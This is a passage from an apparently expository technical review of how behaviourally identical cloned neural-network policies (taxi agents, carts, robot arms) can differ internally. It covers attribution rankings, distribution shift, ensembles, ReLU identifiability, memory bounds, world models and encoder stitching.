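where d is the difference between an input's two ranks. For policies 1 and 41, the squared differences add up to 22, so ρ = 1 − 132/990, or about 0.87. The least similar pair in the table, policies 4 and 14, still has a correlation of 0.85.

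In every listed ranking, "done" comes first, fuel and the taxi's two coordinates take places two to four in some order, and "passenger on board" is fifth. The rankings differ mainly in how they order the five less important inputs. Only 720 of the 3.6 million possible rankings of ten inputs fit this pattern. If each clone's ranking were random, even one matching pair among the 82 clones would be very unlikely, but the table contains 15. These figures could overstate the similarity, because a ranking that several clones share is likely to be a typical one, and the unlisted clones' rankings may be further apart.

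Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) also needed a baseline for judging how seriously rankings disagree in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, relies on random sampling, so repeated runs can rank the inputs differently even for the same network and case. They compared this disagreement with the disagreement among artificial rankings, made by randomly disturbing a common order. Gradients involve no sampling, so differences between two clones' rankings don't come from sampling noise. But two inputs with almost equal scores can swap places after a tiny change in the network, and a ranking doesn't show how close the scores were.

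### What a gradient can and cannot reveal

A gradient describes how the network's output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount, but the taxi's inputs are whole numbers. Its tank can hold three or four units of fuel, for example, but not 3.01. The gradient at three units therefore depends on how the network would respond to fuel levels that cannot occur.

Suppose a taxi should refuel when it has three units of fuel or fewer and drive on when it has four or more. One network might score driving on as fuel minus 3.5, and drive on whenever the score is positive. This score has a slope of 1 at every fuel level. In a second network, the score might stay at −0.5 up to a fuel level of 3.25, climb steeply to 0.5 at 3.75 and stay there. The two taxis would always act alike, but the second score has a slope of 0 at every whole number, so the attribution for fuel would be zero even though the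 taxi's choice depends only on fuel. Gross shows that two ordinary hidden units are enough to build a similar step.

The choice of output used to compute the gradient also matters. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) points out that adding the same quantity to every action's raw score changes no probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. For example, adding five times the fuel level to every score raises each score's gradient with respect to fuel by 5 but leaves the policy unchanged. Gross and colleagues describe their attributions only as the effect of a small change on "the network's output". If they used raw scores, some of the differences between the clones' attributions could come from added quantities that don't affect the policy. Gradients of the probabilities would not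 have this problem.

Other attribution methods have weaknesses too. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans et al., 2017) compared two handwritten-digit classifiers with the same weights and outputs. One received pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Plain gradients were the same for both networks, but multiplying each gradient by its input, another common method, gave different maps. With that method as δ, two networks that differ only in how they encode black and white would form a Rashomon pair.

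One reason for caution about the rankings is that all those listed put "done" first. This input is 0 throughout a run and changes only when the run is over, so it cannot explain why the taxi drives north in one state and picks up a passenger in another. The top rank therefore does not identify the input that guides the taxi's decisions. The dataset covers all the states of the MDP, presumably including finished ones, where the action no longer matters and the expert's entry is arbitrary. One conjecture is that the clones learned a sharp switch to that arbitrary action, which would give "done" a large gradient in ordinary states too.

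The chains used to establish identical behaviour contain only the states that a clone reaches, but the attributions used to compare the networks cover the whole dataset. In 2022, a taxi policy trained by trial and error reached 252 of the 8,576 states in the two-job version, about 3%. If the clones reach a similar share, most of each attribution score comes from states they never enter, where nobody has shown that they choose the same actions. Some of the variation in the rankings may therefore arise because the clones would choose different actions in those states.

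Gross's 2026 experiments show how large such disagreements can be. Two taxi networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of states and still completed both jobs with certainty, because their mistakes were in states that did not affect the result. A language model wrote those networks' weights directly, without training, whereas the 100 clones were trained on every state and so probably agree far more often. Calculating the attributions only over states in the shared chain would show whether the rankings still differ where behaviour is known to match.

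In each of those states, all 82 clones choose the same action. A test that replaced one such state with another and recorded only the chosen action would therefore give the same result for every clone. The differences in the rankings must reflect other differences between the clones, such as how confident they are, how they respond to impossible inputs between the real states, or what they would do in states they never reach.

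These are all differences in the input-output function. If two networks gave exactly the same output for every possible input, including fractional ones, their gradients would also be equal, however differently they worked inside. Different gradients therefore show that two clones compute different functions, and so that their mechanisms differ in some way, but not how they differ. Apicella and colleagues found that when networks predicted the same class for the same input, their attributions still differed, usually more after a change in the initial weights than after a change in the order of the data. They call this evidence that the networks associate their predictions with different inputs, but not conclusive evidence of different causal mechanisms.

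### Five identical clones on a longer task

Changing the task gave more direct evidence of a difference between clones. Gross and colleagues took a Rashomon set of five clones and raised the number of jobs from five to as many as ten. They number these clones 1 to 5 but do not confirm that the numbers match those in the ranking table, so A to E are safer labels here. The figures are each clone's exact probability of completing all the jobs.

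| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 jobs | 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clone B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| Clone C | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clone D | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clone E | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the five | 1 | 0.875 | 0.423 | 0.046 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Permissive policy, best choices | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
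| Optimal policy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At seven jobs, clone B always succeeds, and clones A and C always fail. No test on the original task could have distinguished them, because their chains on that task were identical. A clone picked at random from the five would have had a 42% chance of completing seven jobs.

The number of jobs affects only when a run ends, so the clones still behave identically until the fifth passenger gets out. Every failure comes after that, when the taxi has completed five or more jobs and still has to work, a situation that never occurs in the expert dataset. The city, the fuel rules and the passengers are unchanged, and a person would see no reason to drive differently on the sixth job. But the count of completed jobs is one of the network's inputs, and training had not determined how the clones would respond to values beyond the range in the data.

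Gross found the same pattern in the networks written by a language model. Six of these networks were designed for two jobs, and all six completed both with probability 1. On a version with three jobs, four still succeeded with probability 1, and the other two succeeded with probability 0. Gross traced the two failures to states after the second job, which the original property could not test.

Gross and colleagues conclude that "internal differences manifest under distribution shift". In one sense the table proves this, regardless of the attribution rankings. The five clones diverged, so they must compute different functions, and their mechanisms must differ somewhere.

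Whether the rankings are related to the divergence is less clear. All 82 clones come from different seeds and have different weights, including those that share a ranking. Policies 5, 15 and 50, for example, rank all ten inputs identically. If these three diverged later in longer tasks than clones A to E did, the ranking would be capturing something important, but if they diverged as much, it would be no use for predicting which clones diverge. The study does not make this comparison, and it leaves the relation between attributions and particular kinds of shift to future work. Five clones would in any case be too few to establish such a relation.

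### Combining the clones

The original task doesn't show which clone will last longest, so one option is to use several together. In the majority vote, each of the five clones proposes an action in every state, and the taxi takes the most common one. The vote completes both six and seven jobs with probability 1, while the clones average 0.875 for six jobs and 0.423 for seven. Two of the clones always fail at seven jobs and a third usually does, but the vote can still succeed because the clones need not make their mistakes in the same states. A clone that is wrong in one state may be outvoted there and still be part of a correct majority in another.

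Voting fails when most of the clones make the same mistake. At eight jobs the vote scores 0, while clone B alone scores 0.23, and clone B does at least as well as the vote at every length. The vote does better than a clone chosen at random, which is a fair comparison for a developer who cannot identify clone B. The objection from Fisher and colleagues also applies. There are about 27 million ways to choose five clones from 82, and the study reports the result of one. Another five might do better or worse.

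The permissive policy combines the clones in a looser way. In each state s it allows any action that at least one of the five would take:

τ(s) = {π_A(s), π_B(s), π_C(s), π_D(s), π_E(s)}

Suppose the taxi is low on fuel, and four clones would drive to the next passenger while one would go to the gas station. If the clones vote, the taxi drives to the passenger and may run out of fuel on the way. The permissive policy allows both actions, so applying it leaves a smaller MDP instead of a Markov chain. Storm can then search this MDP for the best action in each state.

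The permissive policy's score of 1 at every length comes from that search. It means that one can complete all ten jobs by always choosing the right action from those the clones propose, but other permitted choices can fail. For instance, following clone A throughout leads to certain failure at seven jobs, and following the majority fails at eight. The worst case is therefore no better than 0.5 at six jobs and is 0 from seven jobs on.

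Permissive policies originally came with a stronger guarantee. In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) let a controller choose among several actions at run time, in case one became unavailable. They call a permissive policy sound only if the required property holds whichever allowed actions the controller takes. In their example, a robot has to reach its destination in at most five moves on average. It may set off south or east, because one route takes 3.5 moves on average and the other takes 5. By this standard, the taxi's permissive policy is sound for five jobs and unsound for six or more. Gross and colleagues say that it outperforms both the individual clones and the vote, but they are comparing the best result its allowed actions could produce with the results of policies that have to choose among actions themselves.

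The main advantage of the smaller MDP is that it reduces computation. For the longer task, Storm has to process 6,209 states and 12,149 transitions, which is about 9% of the full model's 72,064 states and less than 4% of its 335,544 transitions. Because no policy can succeed with a probability above 1, a score of 1 in the smaller model proves that its best policy is also optimal in the full model, even if the full model is never built. A lower score would not have shown whether the clones had all overlooked a better action.

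## What does matching behaviour fix about a network's inside, and what does it leave free?

Clones that take the same actions in every state they visit can differ inside, as the taxi policies did, for several reasons. The most trivial is that many different sets of weights produce exactly the same function. Others are gaps in the data and the way a policy picks a single action from its scores. But matching behaviour limits how much the clones can differ. A robot that has to act on something it saw ten seconds earlier, for example, must keep some trace of it in the meantime, whatever seed its training started from.

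### Weights that can change without effect

Many networks, including those for ACAS Xu, use ReLU (rectified linear) hidden units, which output zero unless their weighted sum is positive. The sum usually includes a constant called the bias. Suppose a unit has one input x, a weight of 2 and a bias of −1, and the next layer multiplies its output by 3. The unit then contributes

3 × max(0, 2x − 1)

to the network's output. Doubling the weight and the bias and halving the output weight gives 1.5 × max(0, 4x − 2). At x = 1 both expressions equal 3, and at x = 0 both equal 0. They agree everywhere, because doubling the number inside the brackets doubles what comes out. Any other positive factor would work too.

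The order of the hidden units in a layer doesn't affect the network's behaviour either. If two units swap places along with all their connections, the next layer receives the same sum as before. Ten units can be arranged in 3,628,800 different orders, each with its own list of weights.

Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, point out that every ReLU network has these two symmetries and that some networks have more. Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability*, give a simple case in which all of a unit's output weights are zero, so its input weights can take any values. Similarly, if two units have the same input weights and biases, only the sum of their output weights affects the network's output, so weights of 1 and 2 give the same result as 5 and −2.

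Comparing two clones weight by weight therefore makes them look more different than they are. Rescaling and reordering also change the representation, since a unit's activity may double or appear under another unit's number. But they don't change the function or its gradients, so they can't explain why the taxi clones ranked their inputs differently.

### Inputs that always agree

Suppose a controller computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in every training state x₁ and x₂ are equal and the correct output is their common value. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all fit perfectly, as does any other pair that adds up to 1. If the inputs later differ, say x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 2, these three controllers output 4, 2 and 3. The line-following and wall-following carts differ in this way. Here the gradients do show which inputs each controller relies on, because they are just the weights.

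These controllers fit the training data equally well, so the starting weights, which are set by the seed, determine which one training produces. In each training step, the slope of the loss with respect to a weight is an error term multiplied by that weight's input. The two inputs are equal, so both weights change by the same amount and the difference between them stays at its initial value. A run that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3), while one that starts at (−0.2, 0.4) ends at (0.2, 0.8). The first controller relies mainly on x₁ and the second mainly on x₂. The same argument applies to the first layer of a deep network, where each hidden unit keeps its initial difference between the two weights.

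A penalty on large weights changes this by pushing the weights towards an even split, because 0.5² + 0.5² is smaller than 1² + 0². Different seeds will then tend to agree, but only because the developer chose to use the penalty. The expert may not weight the two equally. Where the painted line bends away from the wall, a cart that does will steer between them without following either.

Inputs don't have to be equal for this to happen. If the cart always moved at one metre per second during the recordings, a weight of 5 on speed and a bias of 0 fit exactly as well as a weight of 0 and a bias of 5. At two metres per second, the two networks output 10 and 5. The same freedom exists whenever one input can be worked out from the others throughout the data. If that relationship fails in only a few states, the data still barely constrain the weights, because fitting those states hardly lowers the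 average loss. Researchers call it causal confusion when a clone relies on an input that merely accompanies the expert's real reason for acting.

### Room in the choice of action

A cloned cart that always takes its top-scoring action matches the expert as long as it scores the expert's action highest. Suppose the expert steers left in some state. One clone gives left, straight and right the raw scores 2.0, 1.9 and −3, and another gives them 9, 0 and 8. Both steer left, but after a softmax the first gives straight a probability of 47%, while the second gives right 27% and straight almost nothing. If a safety system blocked the left turn, the first clone would go straight and the second would turn right.

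Matching a choice constrains the weights much less than matching a number. If a clone had to give left a score of exactly 2.0, that would be an equation in the weights, and each such equation usually removes one dimension from the set of weights that fit. To steer left, the clone only has to score left above straight and above right, which gives two inequalities. If both hold with some margin, they still hold after a small enough change to all the weights. The same is true for any finite number of states, because the smallest of their margins is still positive. So if a clone picks a clear winner in each state it visits, all networks with close enough weights take the same actions in those states, and adding more states never removes a dimension.

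The logarithmic loss constrains the network slightly more than this, since it keeps falling as the expert's action becomes more probable. But where the expert always takes the same action in a given situation, no finite scores bring the loss to zero, so the final margins between scores depend partly on how long training lasted. If the operator lets the clone sample its actions, the scores are less free to vary, because the probabilities then become part of the behaviour.

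### Different ways to remember

The controllers discussed so far choose an action from the current state. A controller that observes only part of the state may also need a memory, and it can store the same information in many ways.

A linear controller with memory works as follows. Its memory at step t is a list of numbers h_t. It updates the memory from the next observation x_t and reads its output from the result:

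h_{t+1} = A h_t + B x_t

y_{t+1} = C h_{t+1}

A, B and C are matrices (tables of weights). For any invertible matrix T, a second controller can store T h wherever the first stores h. The second controller has to undo T before it applies A or C, so its matrices are TAT⁻¹, TB and CT⁻¹. If its starting memory is also T times the first controller's, the two give the same output after every sequence of observations.

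For example, suppose a cart's controller predicts the cart's next distance from an obstacle. One version stores the last two readings and outputs twice the newer one minus the older one. Another stores the latest reading and the change since the previous one, and outputs their sum. After readings of 10 metres and then 8 metres, the first computes 2 × 8 − 10 = 6 and the second computes 8 + (−2) = 6. Here T is the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, −1), which turns (newer, older) into (newer, change). Only the second controller stores the change in distance, but the contents of either memory can be computed from the other. If two linear controllers store no more numbers than they need and their outputs match for every possible sequence of observations, they can differ only by such a change of coordinates.

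In 1956 Edward Moore studied how much an experimenter can learn about a machine's internal state by feeding it inputs and watching its outputs. Under his definitions, set out in *Inexhaustible uncertainty*, a page from the University of Auckland, two states are indistinguishable if every sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both. A machine can have any number of such duplicate states, and no experiment on its inputs and outputs will reveal them. Moore also proved that in some machines, for every pair of states, some experiment can tell them apart, but no single experiment can determine which state the machine started in.

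A machine with a lamp and two buttons shows how this can happen. The lamp is off in states 1, 2 and 3 and on in state 4. Button A takes states 1 and 3 to state 4, and state 2 to state 1. Button B takes states 1 and 2 to state 3, and state 3 to state 4. Either button takes state 4 to state 2. Suppose the machine starts in state 1. If the experimenter presses A first, the lamp comes on, which rules out state 2 as the starting state. But a machine that started in state 3 would also now be in state 4, so no later test can tell whether the machine started in state 1 or state 3. Pressing B first rules out state 3 as the starting state, but states 1 and 2 both lead to state 3, so no later test can tell those two apart.

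This limit matters less for a clone, because a tester can copy a program, start each copy in the same state and give each one a different input. But copies do not help with indistinguishable states. They also cannot show what would happen in a longer experiment, since another machine could give the same outputs for as long as the tester watched and different ones afterwards.

### Right on time, wrong a moment later

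A simple recall task from computational neuroscience gives a small example of this. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, consider a network that receives a brief pulse and has to output the pulse's size after a fixed delay. The task does not constrain the output at any other time.

With one hidden unit, the network has an input weight b and a connection w from the unit to itself. Setting the output weight to 1, a pulse of size 1 produces an output at time t of

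b × e^(−(1 − w)t)

If the delay is 1, the task requires only that this equal 1 at t = 1, so b must be e^(1 − w). That leaves w free, and every value of w gives a different solution. Two of them are:

| Network | w | b | Output at time 0 | Output at time 1 | Output at time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds its value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Starts high and decays | 0 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 1 | 0.37 |

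Both networks are perfect at a delay of 1. If someone changes the delay to 2 without retraining them, the first is still right and the second outputs 0.37.

Solutions vary much more when the network has more units. Qian and Pehlevan sort them by measures such as weight size and total activity. The solution with the smallest weights keeps the stimulus in one lasting pattern of activity. A network can instead keep total activity low by passing the signal along a chain of units and amplifying it just before the output is due. A longer chain needs less activity but is more sensitive to noise, because the amplification also magnifies any disturbance along the way. Qian and Pehlevan prove that for a delay τ, the total activity multiplied by a measure of sensitivity to noise is at least τ².

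They also show that ordinary gradient descent from small starting weights tends to find the lasting pattern, although nothing in the task favours it. Networks trained from different seeds may therefore differ little even where the task allows them to differ, because every run shares the same training method and its biases. How much trained networks vary has to be measured.

In a more realistic test, Qian and Pehlevan trained nonlinear networks to reproduce a one-dimensional summary of brain activity recorded in mice that had to remember a cue for "left" or "right" until a signal to respond. The training targets stopped just after that signal. In the recordings from the later period, activity faded, but more slowly than the output of networks trained with a strong penalty on activity. The output of networks trained with a strong penalty on weights did not fade at all.

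### What a whole function determines

Matching numerical outputs on every possible input fixes far more of a network's inside than matching actions on visited states. Take a network with one input and one ReLU unit, whose output is zero up to x = 0.5 and then rises with a slope of 6. The position of the kink fixes the bias divided by the weight at −0.5. The slope fixes the weight multiplied by the output weight at 6, and the flat part on the left means that the weight is positive. The only freedom left is the rescaling described earlier. For example, a weight of 2 with an output weight of 3 fits, and so does a weight of 4 with an output weight of 1.5.

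In a network with two inputs, each unit in the first layer makes a straight fold in the graph of the output. A unit in a later layer makes a fold that bends wherever it crosses the fold of an earlier unit. Rolnick and Körding proved that the bends show which unit belongs to which layer, and that the size of each bend gives the weight between the two units. Their result covers almost every network in which the folds of connected units cross and every unit makes a visible fold where it switches on or off. They also wrote an algorithm that searches for folds by querying a network on chosen inputs. It recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

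*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) extended this to nearly all network sizes. If the input and every hidden layer have at least two units, there is always some setting of the weights that the function determines up to reordering and rescaling, and the same holds for every setting close enough to it. Rescaling removes one degree of freedom per hidden unit. For example, a network with ten inputs, one hidden layer of 64 units and six outputs has 1,094 weights and biases, so its function can vary in 1,030 independent ways.

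"Most" in Grillo and Montúfar's title refers to architectures, and their theorem does not guarantee that a particular trained network has this property. They also construct networks from which one cannot remove any unit, but whose weights can still vary continuously, beyond simple rescaling, without changing the function.

*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023) gives conditions under which two networks of the same architecture that match on part of the input space must have the same weights, up to reordering and rescaling, and so must match everywhere. This guarantee would be very useful for clones, but it needs a region that contains enough of the folds. If a unit switches on only outside the region, where it does so cannot be determined from the outputs inside it.

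A list of visited states generally gives much less. Suppose we know that a network outputs 0, 3 and 9 at x = 0, 1 and 2. These values fit the single unit 3 × max(0, 2x − 1). If we know that the network has only one hidden unit, they even determine it up to rescaling. But a network with two units could also compute

3 × max(0, x) + 3 × max(0, x − 1)

which gives the same three values. At x = 0.5, the first network outputs 0 and the second outputs 1.5. Stock and Gribonval found conditions under which a well-chosen finite set of inputs does determine a network's weights, but only locally: it rules out other networks with nearby weights, apart from rescaled ones, while a very different network may still fit. The choice of inputs also has to suit the network, and an expert's route through a building was not chosen for that purpose.

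Identical induced Markov chains provide even less information because they contain no scores. The argument about margins shows that a whole region of weights can produce the same actions in a finite number of states. The cart's two braking rules also always give the same action, but one bases it on distances and the other on times. The theorems about ReLU networks require the numbers behind the actions to match.

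### The least that a clone must remember

Matching an expert's actions can still constrain a network's internals when the network has to remember. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation Under Partial Observability*, calculated how much memory is required in bits. One bit separates two equally likely possibilities, and two bits separate four.

The behavioural quotient puts two states in the same group if they look the same to the policy and the expert would act the same way in both. If a robot arm is holding one of 100 objects, but the expert would put them all on the same shelf, all 100 states belong to one group. A clone can choose its current action without telling apart the states in a group.

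That isn't enough for a task with a delay. In one of their examples, a robot sees two cues at the start, one for the side on which to grasp an object and one for the slot in which to place it. Then it waits. Every expert waits in the same way, so the present action requires no memory. But the robot must keep both cues for later:

| Stage | Needed for the present action | Needed in memory |
|---|---|---|
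| Waiting to grasp | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Waiting to place | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| After placing | 0 bits | 0 bits |

If the robot saw the slot cue again just before placing the object, it would not need to remember the cue.

To calculate the requirement in general, Li and colleagues work backwards from the end of the task, comparing histories, meaning everything the policy has observed and done so far. At the last step, two histories are compatible if they share the same latest observation and the expert behaves the same way after both. At any earlier step, they must also remain compatible after every continuation that could follow both. If a later observation is certain to separate two histories before the difference matters, no continuation from that point on can follow both, so they count as compatible and the memory need not separate them.

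The theorem is that any policy that copies the expert exactly must remember at least which of these groups of compatible histories its own history belongs to. This minimum averages H(Γ_t | O_t) bits, the uncertainty about the group Γ_t that remains once the current observation O_t is known. A policy that stores only the group reaches the minimum at every step of the task.

The theorem requires the clone to match the expert's action probabilities exactly for the whole task, update its memory deterministically and store information nowhere else. Each observation must have a finite number of groups, and the observable history must determine how the expert behaves. Bratko's human operators, who acted on goals that no instrument measured, would break this last condition. Compatibility must also be transitive, so if history 1 is compatible with 2, and 2 with 3, 1 must be compatible with 3. This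 can fail when histories 1 and 3 share a continuation that 2 does not. A minimum still exists then, but there is no single natural set of groups, and finding the best one takes a search.

Any exact clone must keep these distinctions, whatever its seed. Clones can label the groups differently, as the two distance-predicting carts do, and can also store other information.

Li and colleagues tested whether trained policies store more than they need. In one simulated task, a robot arm handled an object with a hidden mass, and the number of possible masses ranged from 4 to 512. The mass changed how the arm moved but never what the expert did, so the theorem requires no memory of it. All eight policies at each number of masses passed the test for remembering what they needed, and they completed the task in 91% to 99% of runs. During the grasp they stored at most 0.10 bits on average, of which no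 more than 0.04 concerned the mass. When the researchers trained a similar memory to identify the mass, it held up to 8.71 bits.

This result does not show that clones generally discard what they don't need. The memory had only 16 possible values, or four bits, so it could not have distinguished all 512 masses. More importantly, the training objective penalised stored information. Ordinary behavioural cloning has no such penalty, so nothing in its objective pushes a network to forget the mass. Even with the penalty, some policies kept more than they needed. In the task with two cues, policies that succeeded in 97% of runs held 1.38 bits after the grasp, where one bit was enough. In another test, the policy had to recall one item from a list, and only the final step revealed which item. By then it needed about one bit, but policies with three-bit lists still held 2.69 bits. Li and colleagues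 suggest that this happened because the penalty could encourage forgetting only at that last step.

A network's small memory can also be misleading, because a policy may store information outside the network. Li and colleagues found that a robot's posture can hold it. For example, if an arm drifts slightly to the left while it waits, the policy could use the arm's position to select a grasp on the left.

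### When competence requires a model of the world

A clone that copies one task may need to store very little information. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues that a controller that can pursue many different goals needs more information about its environment. The paper proves that one can recover a world model from the choices of any sufficiently general and competent agent, however it was trained. A world model here is an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a).

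In the proof, the agent makes a series of choices. Suppose the corridor cart can leave the dock after reaching it, and that going forward from the middle of the corridor succeeds with probability 0.8. The agent chooses between two goals for its next 100 attempts, reaching the dock at most k times or reaching it more than k times. It shows its choice with its first action, turning for one goal and going forward for the other. Because about 80 successes are likely, a competent agent chooses "more than 60" if k is 60 and "at most 95" if k is 95. An observer can estimate the probability of success from the value of k at which the agent switches, without seeing the corridor. The observer then repeats this for the other states and actions.

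Richens and colleagues require the agent to succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, on every goal made up of no more than n sub-goals. For a transition with probability P, the error in the estimate is then at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a transition's probability P is 0.8 and the agent is at least 90% as successful as the best one, the error is at most 0.19 for goals with up to 11 sub-goals and at most 0.06 for goals with up to 101. An agent that can handle longer plans must therefore contain a more accurate model. Rare transitions are an exception, because a small absolute error can be large compared with a tiny probability.

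The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the full state and acts deterministically. The environment must have a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed probabilities, and every state must be reachable from every other. The corridor in the earlier table fails the last condition, since the cart never leaves the dock. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that act randomly or see only part of the state, and reduced the range of goals they must master. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues still recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals, provided the agents did well on average.

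Most clones are far from general enough for the theorem to apply. A policy that copies an expert on a single task accepts no other goals, so an observer cannot offer it the choices that the proof depends on. Richens and colleagues also proved that even an agent that chooses perfectly among goals for the next step need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. Where the theorem does apply, it shows that the agent's choices contain this information, but not that the network uses a model to plan, or where in the network such a model would be. Two general agents could therefore contain the same knowledge and still work differently.

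Adapting to changes in the environment requires a different kind of knowledge, namely what causes what. Suppose a controller has to predict whether a floor is wet, and in all the recordings a warning lamp is on whenever the floor is wet. A moisture sensor might switch the lamp on, or the lamp might start a cleaning machine that wets the floor. The recordings fit both explanations. But if someone switches the lamp on by hand, the floor stays dry in the first case and gets wet in the second, so the correct prediction depends on which explanation is true.

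Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it can adapt to a large enough range of such changes. Each change can reset or shift one variable regardless of the others, or be a random mixture of such changes. The agent knows which change has occurred. If its decisions are always optimal, one can recover the exact causal model of everything that affects its success. If they fall slightly short of optimal, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall.

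The result holds for almost all environments, except finely balanced ones where a variable has no effect on the average outcome. It assumes that the best decision depends on the environment and that the decision does not influence the variables that determine success. The second assumption suits prediction tasks but not driving, because steering changes where the vehicle goes next. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version for agents whose actions do affect the environment.

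Richens and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that mastering new goals in a fixed environment does not require all of this causal knowledge. If two variables change in the same step, you generally can't tell from transition probabilities alone which one causes the other. A clone trained on recordings from one building has even less information. If nobody there ever switched the lamp on by hand, a clone that treats the lamp as a cause of wet floors can match the expert as well as one that treats it as a symptom.

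## How different are networks that do the same task, by other measures?

The taxi clones' input rankings showed that the clones computed different functions, but not what kind of difference caused this. To compare networks in other ways, researchers can exchange parts between them, compare their hidden activity, or follow how that activity changes over time.

Some of the differences these methods detect are deeper than others. Two networks may hold the same information in different coordinates, like two maps of a city with different directions at the top. They may also differ in geometry, so that one network represents two situations almost identically while another keeps them far apart. The deepest differences are in dynamics, or how hidden activity changes over time, because networks with different dynamics can be using different algorithms for the same task.

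### Exchanging parts between cloned policies

In *Perception Stitching*, Jian, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether part of one cloned policy would work inside another. Each policy controlled a simulated robot arm with two cameras. For each camera, a visual encoder turned the image into 256 numbers. An action decoder then computed a movement from both sets of numbers and the gripper's position. The policies trained on 200 demonstrations of each task until they succeeded 100% of the time.

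The researchers then connected an encoder from one policy to the rest of another and tested the combination without further training. In one case, the first policy had learned with a camera on the robot's hand and another in front, and the second had learned with a close-up camera and another at the side. The combined policy used the hand camera with the first policy's encoder and the side camera with the second policy's encoder.

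The success rates below are averages over seven kinds of camera change, including blur, a fisheye lens and a new position. "No exchange" means the first policy kept its own encoders, one of which had never trained on the new view.

| Task | No exchange | Exchange, no alignment | Exchange, relative representations only | Exchange, full alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a cube | 70.6% | 33.0% | 93.3% | 97.4% |
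| Lift a cube | 45.8% | 18.9% | 85.4% | 91.3% |
| Move a can | 38.4% | 12.4% | 54.2% | 76.2% |
| Stack two cubes | 27.2% | 7.4% | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| Open a door | 26.5% | 3.6% | 26.9% | 60.1% |

Without alignment, an encoder trained on the right view as part of another policy performed worse than one trained on the wrong view as part of the same policy. On a physical robot, unaligned combinations failed all 20 trials of each of four tasks. Aligned combinations succeeded in every trial of the easiest task, reaching for a cube, and in 45% of trials of the hardest, stacking.

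The alignment relies on relative representations, which describe an image by its similarity to a set of reference images, called anchors. Suppose one encoder gives an image the code (1, 0), and a second encoder, whose coordinates are rotated by 90 degrees, gives it (0, 1). A decoder that relies on the first number will receive 1 from the first encoder and 0 from the second. If the first encoder gives two anchors the codes (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), the second gives them (−0.8, 0.6) and (−1, 0). The cosines of the angles between the image's code and the anchors' codes are 0.6 and 0 for both encoders, so a decoder trained on these cosines can work with either.

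In general, if e(s) is an encoder's output for image s, and a₁ to a_k are the anchors, the relative representation is

r(s) = ( cos(e(s), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(s), e(a_k)) )

Rotating, reflecting or rescaling all the codes together leaves these cosines unchanged, and a normalisation step corrects for shifts. Jian and colleagues chose 256 varied images from one dataset as anchors, then replayed the same robot movements in front of the other cameras, so that each anchor showed the same moment in both setups.

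Full alignment adds a training penalty that encourages an encoder's 256 numbers to vary independently. The penalty hardly matters for pushing, where relative representations alone bring success to 93.3%. This suggests the pushing encoders differed mostly in their coordinates. When the researchers plotted the codes of two unaligned pushing encoders, one set looked roughly like a rotated copy of the other. For stacking, however, relative representations alone reach only 32.3%, so rotation and rescaling cannot account for the whole mismatch.

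These results do not isolate the effect of the seed, because the two policies also trained with different cameras. The aligned policies used cosines throughout training, so their success does not prove that the unaligned encoders had learned the same content. *Policy Stitching* (Jian, Lee and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by the same group, varied only the seed. Four policies for the same robot and task ended up with different coordinates, again related by roughly a rotation. Those policies learned by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error with a reward, so this is evidence about seeds but not about cloning.

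One of the 2024 experiments also revealed a dependence that normal operation would have hidden. Each policy had one working camera and received a black image in place of the second. The black image contained no information and its encoding never changed, so the decoder could treat it as a constant. When Jian and colleagues replaced the encoder for the black image with a working encoder from another policy, without alignment, success fell to 73.3% for pushing and 14.0% for stacking. They think 200 demonstrations and limited training were not enough for the decoder to learn to ignore this input completely.

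### Comparing hidden activity

A stitched policy can fail just because the decoder was trained on different coordinates. To test whether two networks hold related information, researchers can record their hidden activity on the same inputs and search for a transformation that matches one recording to the other.

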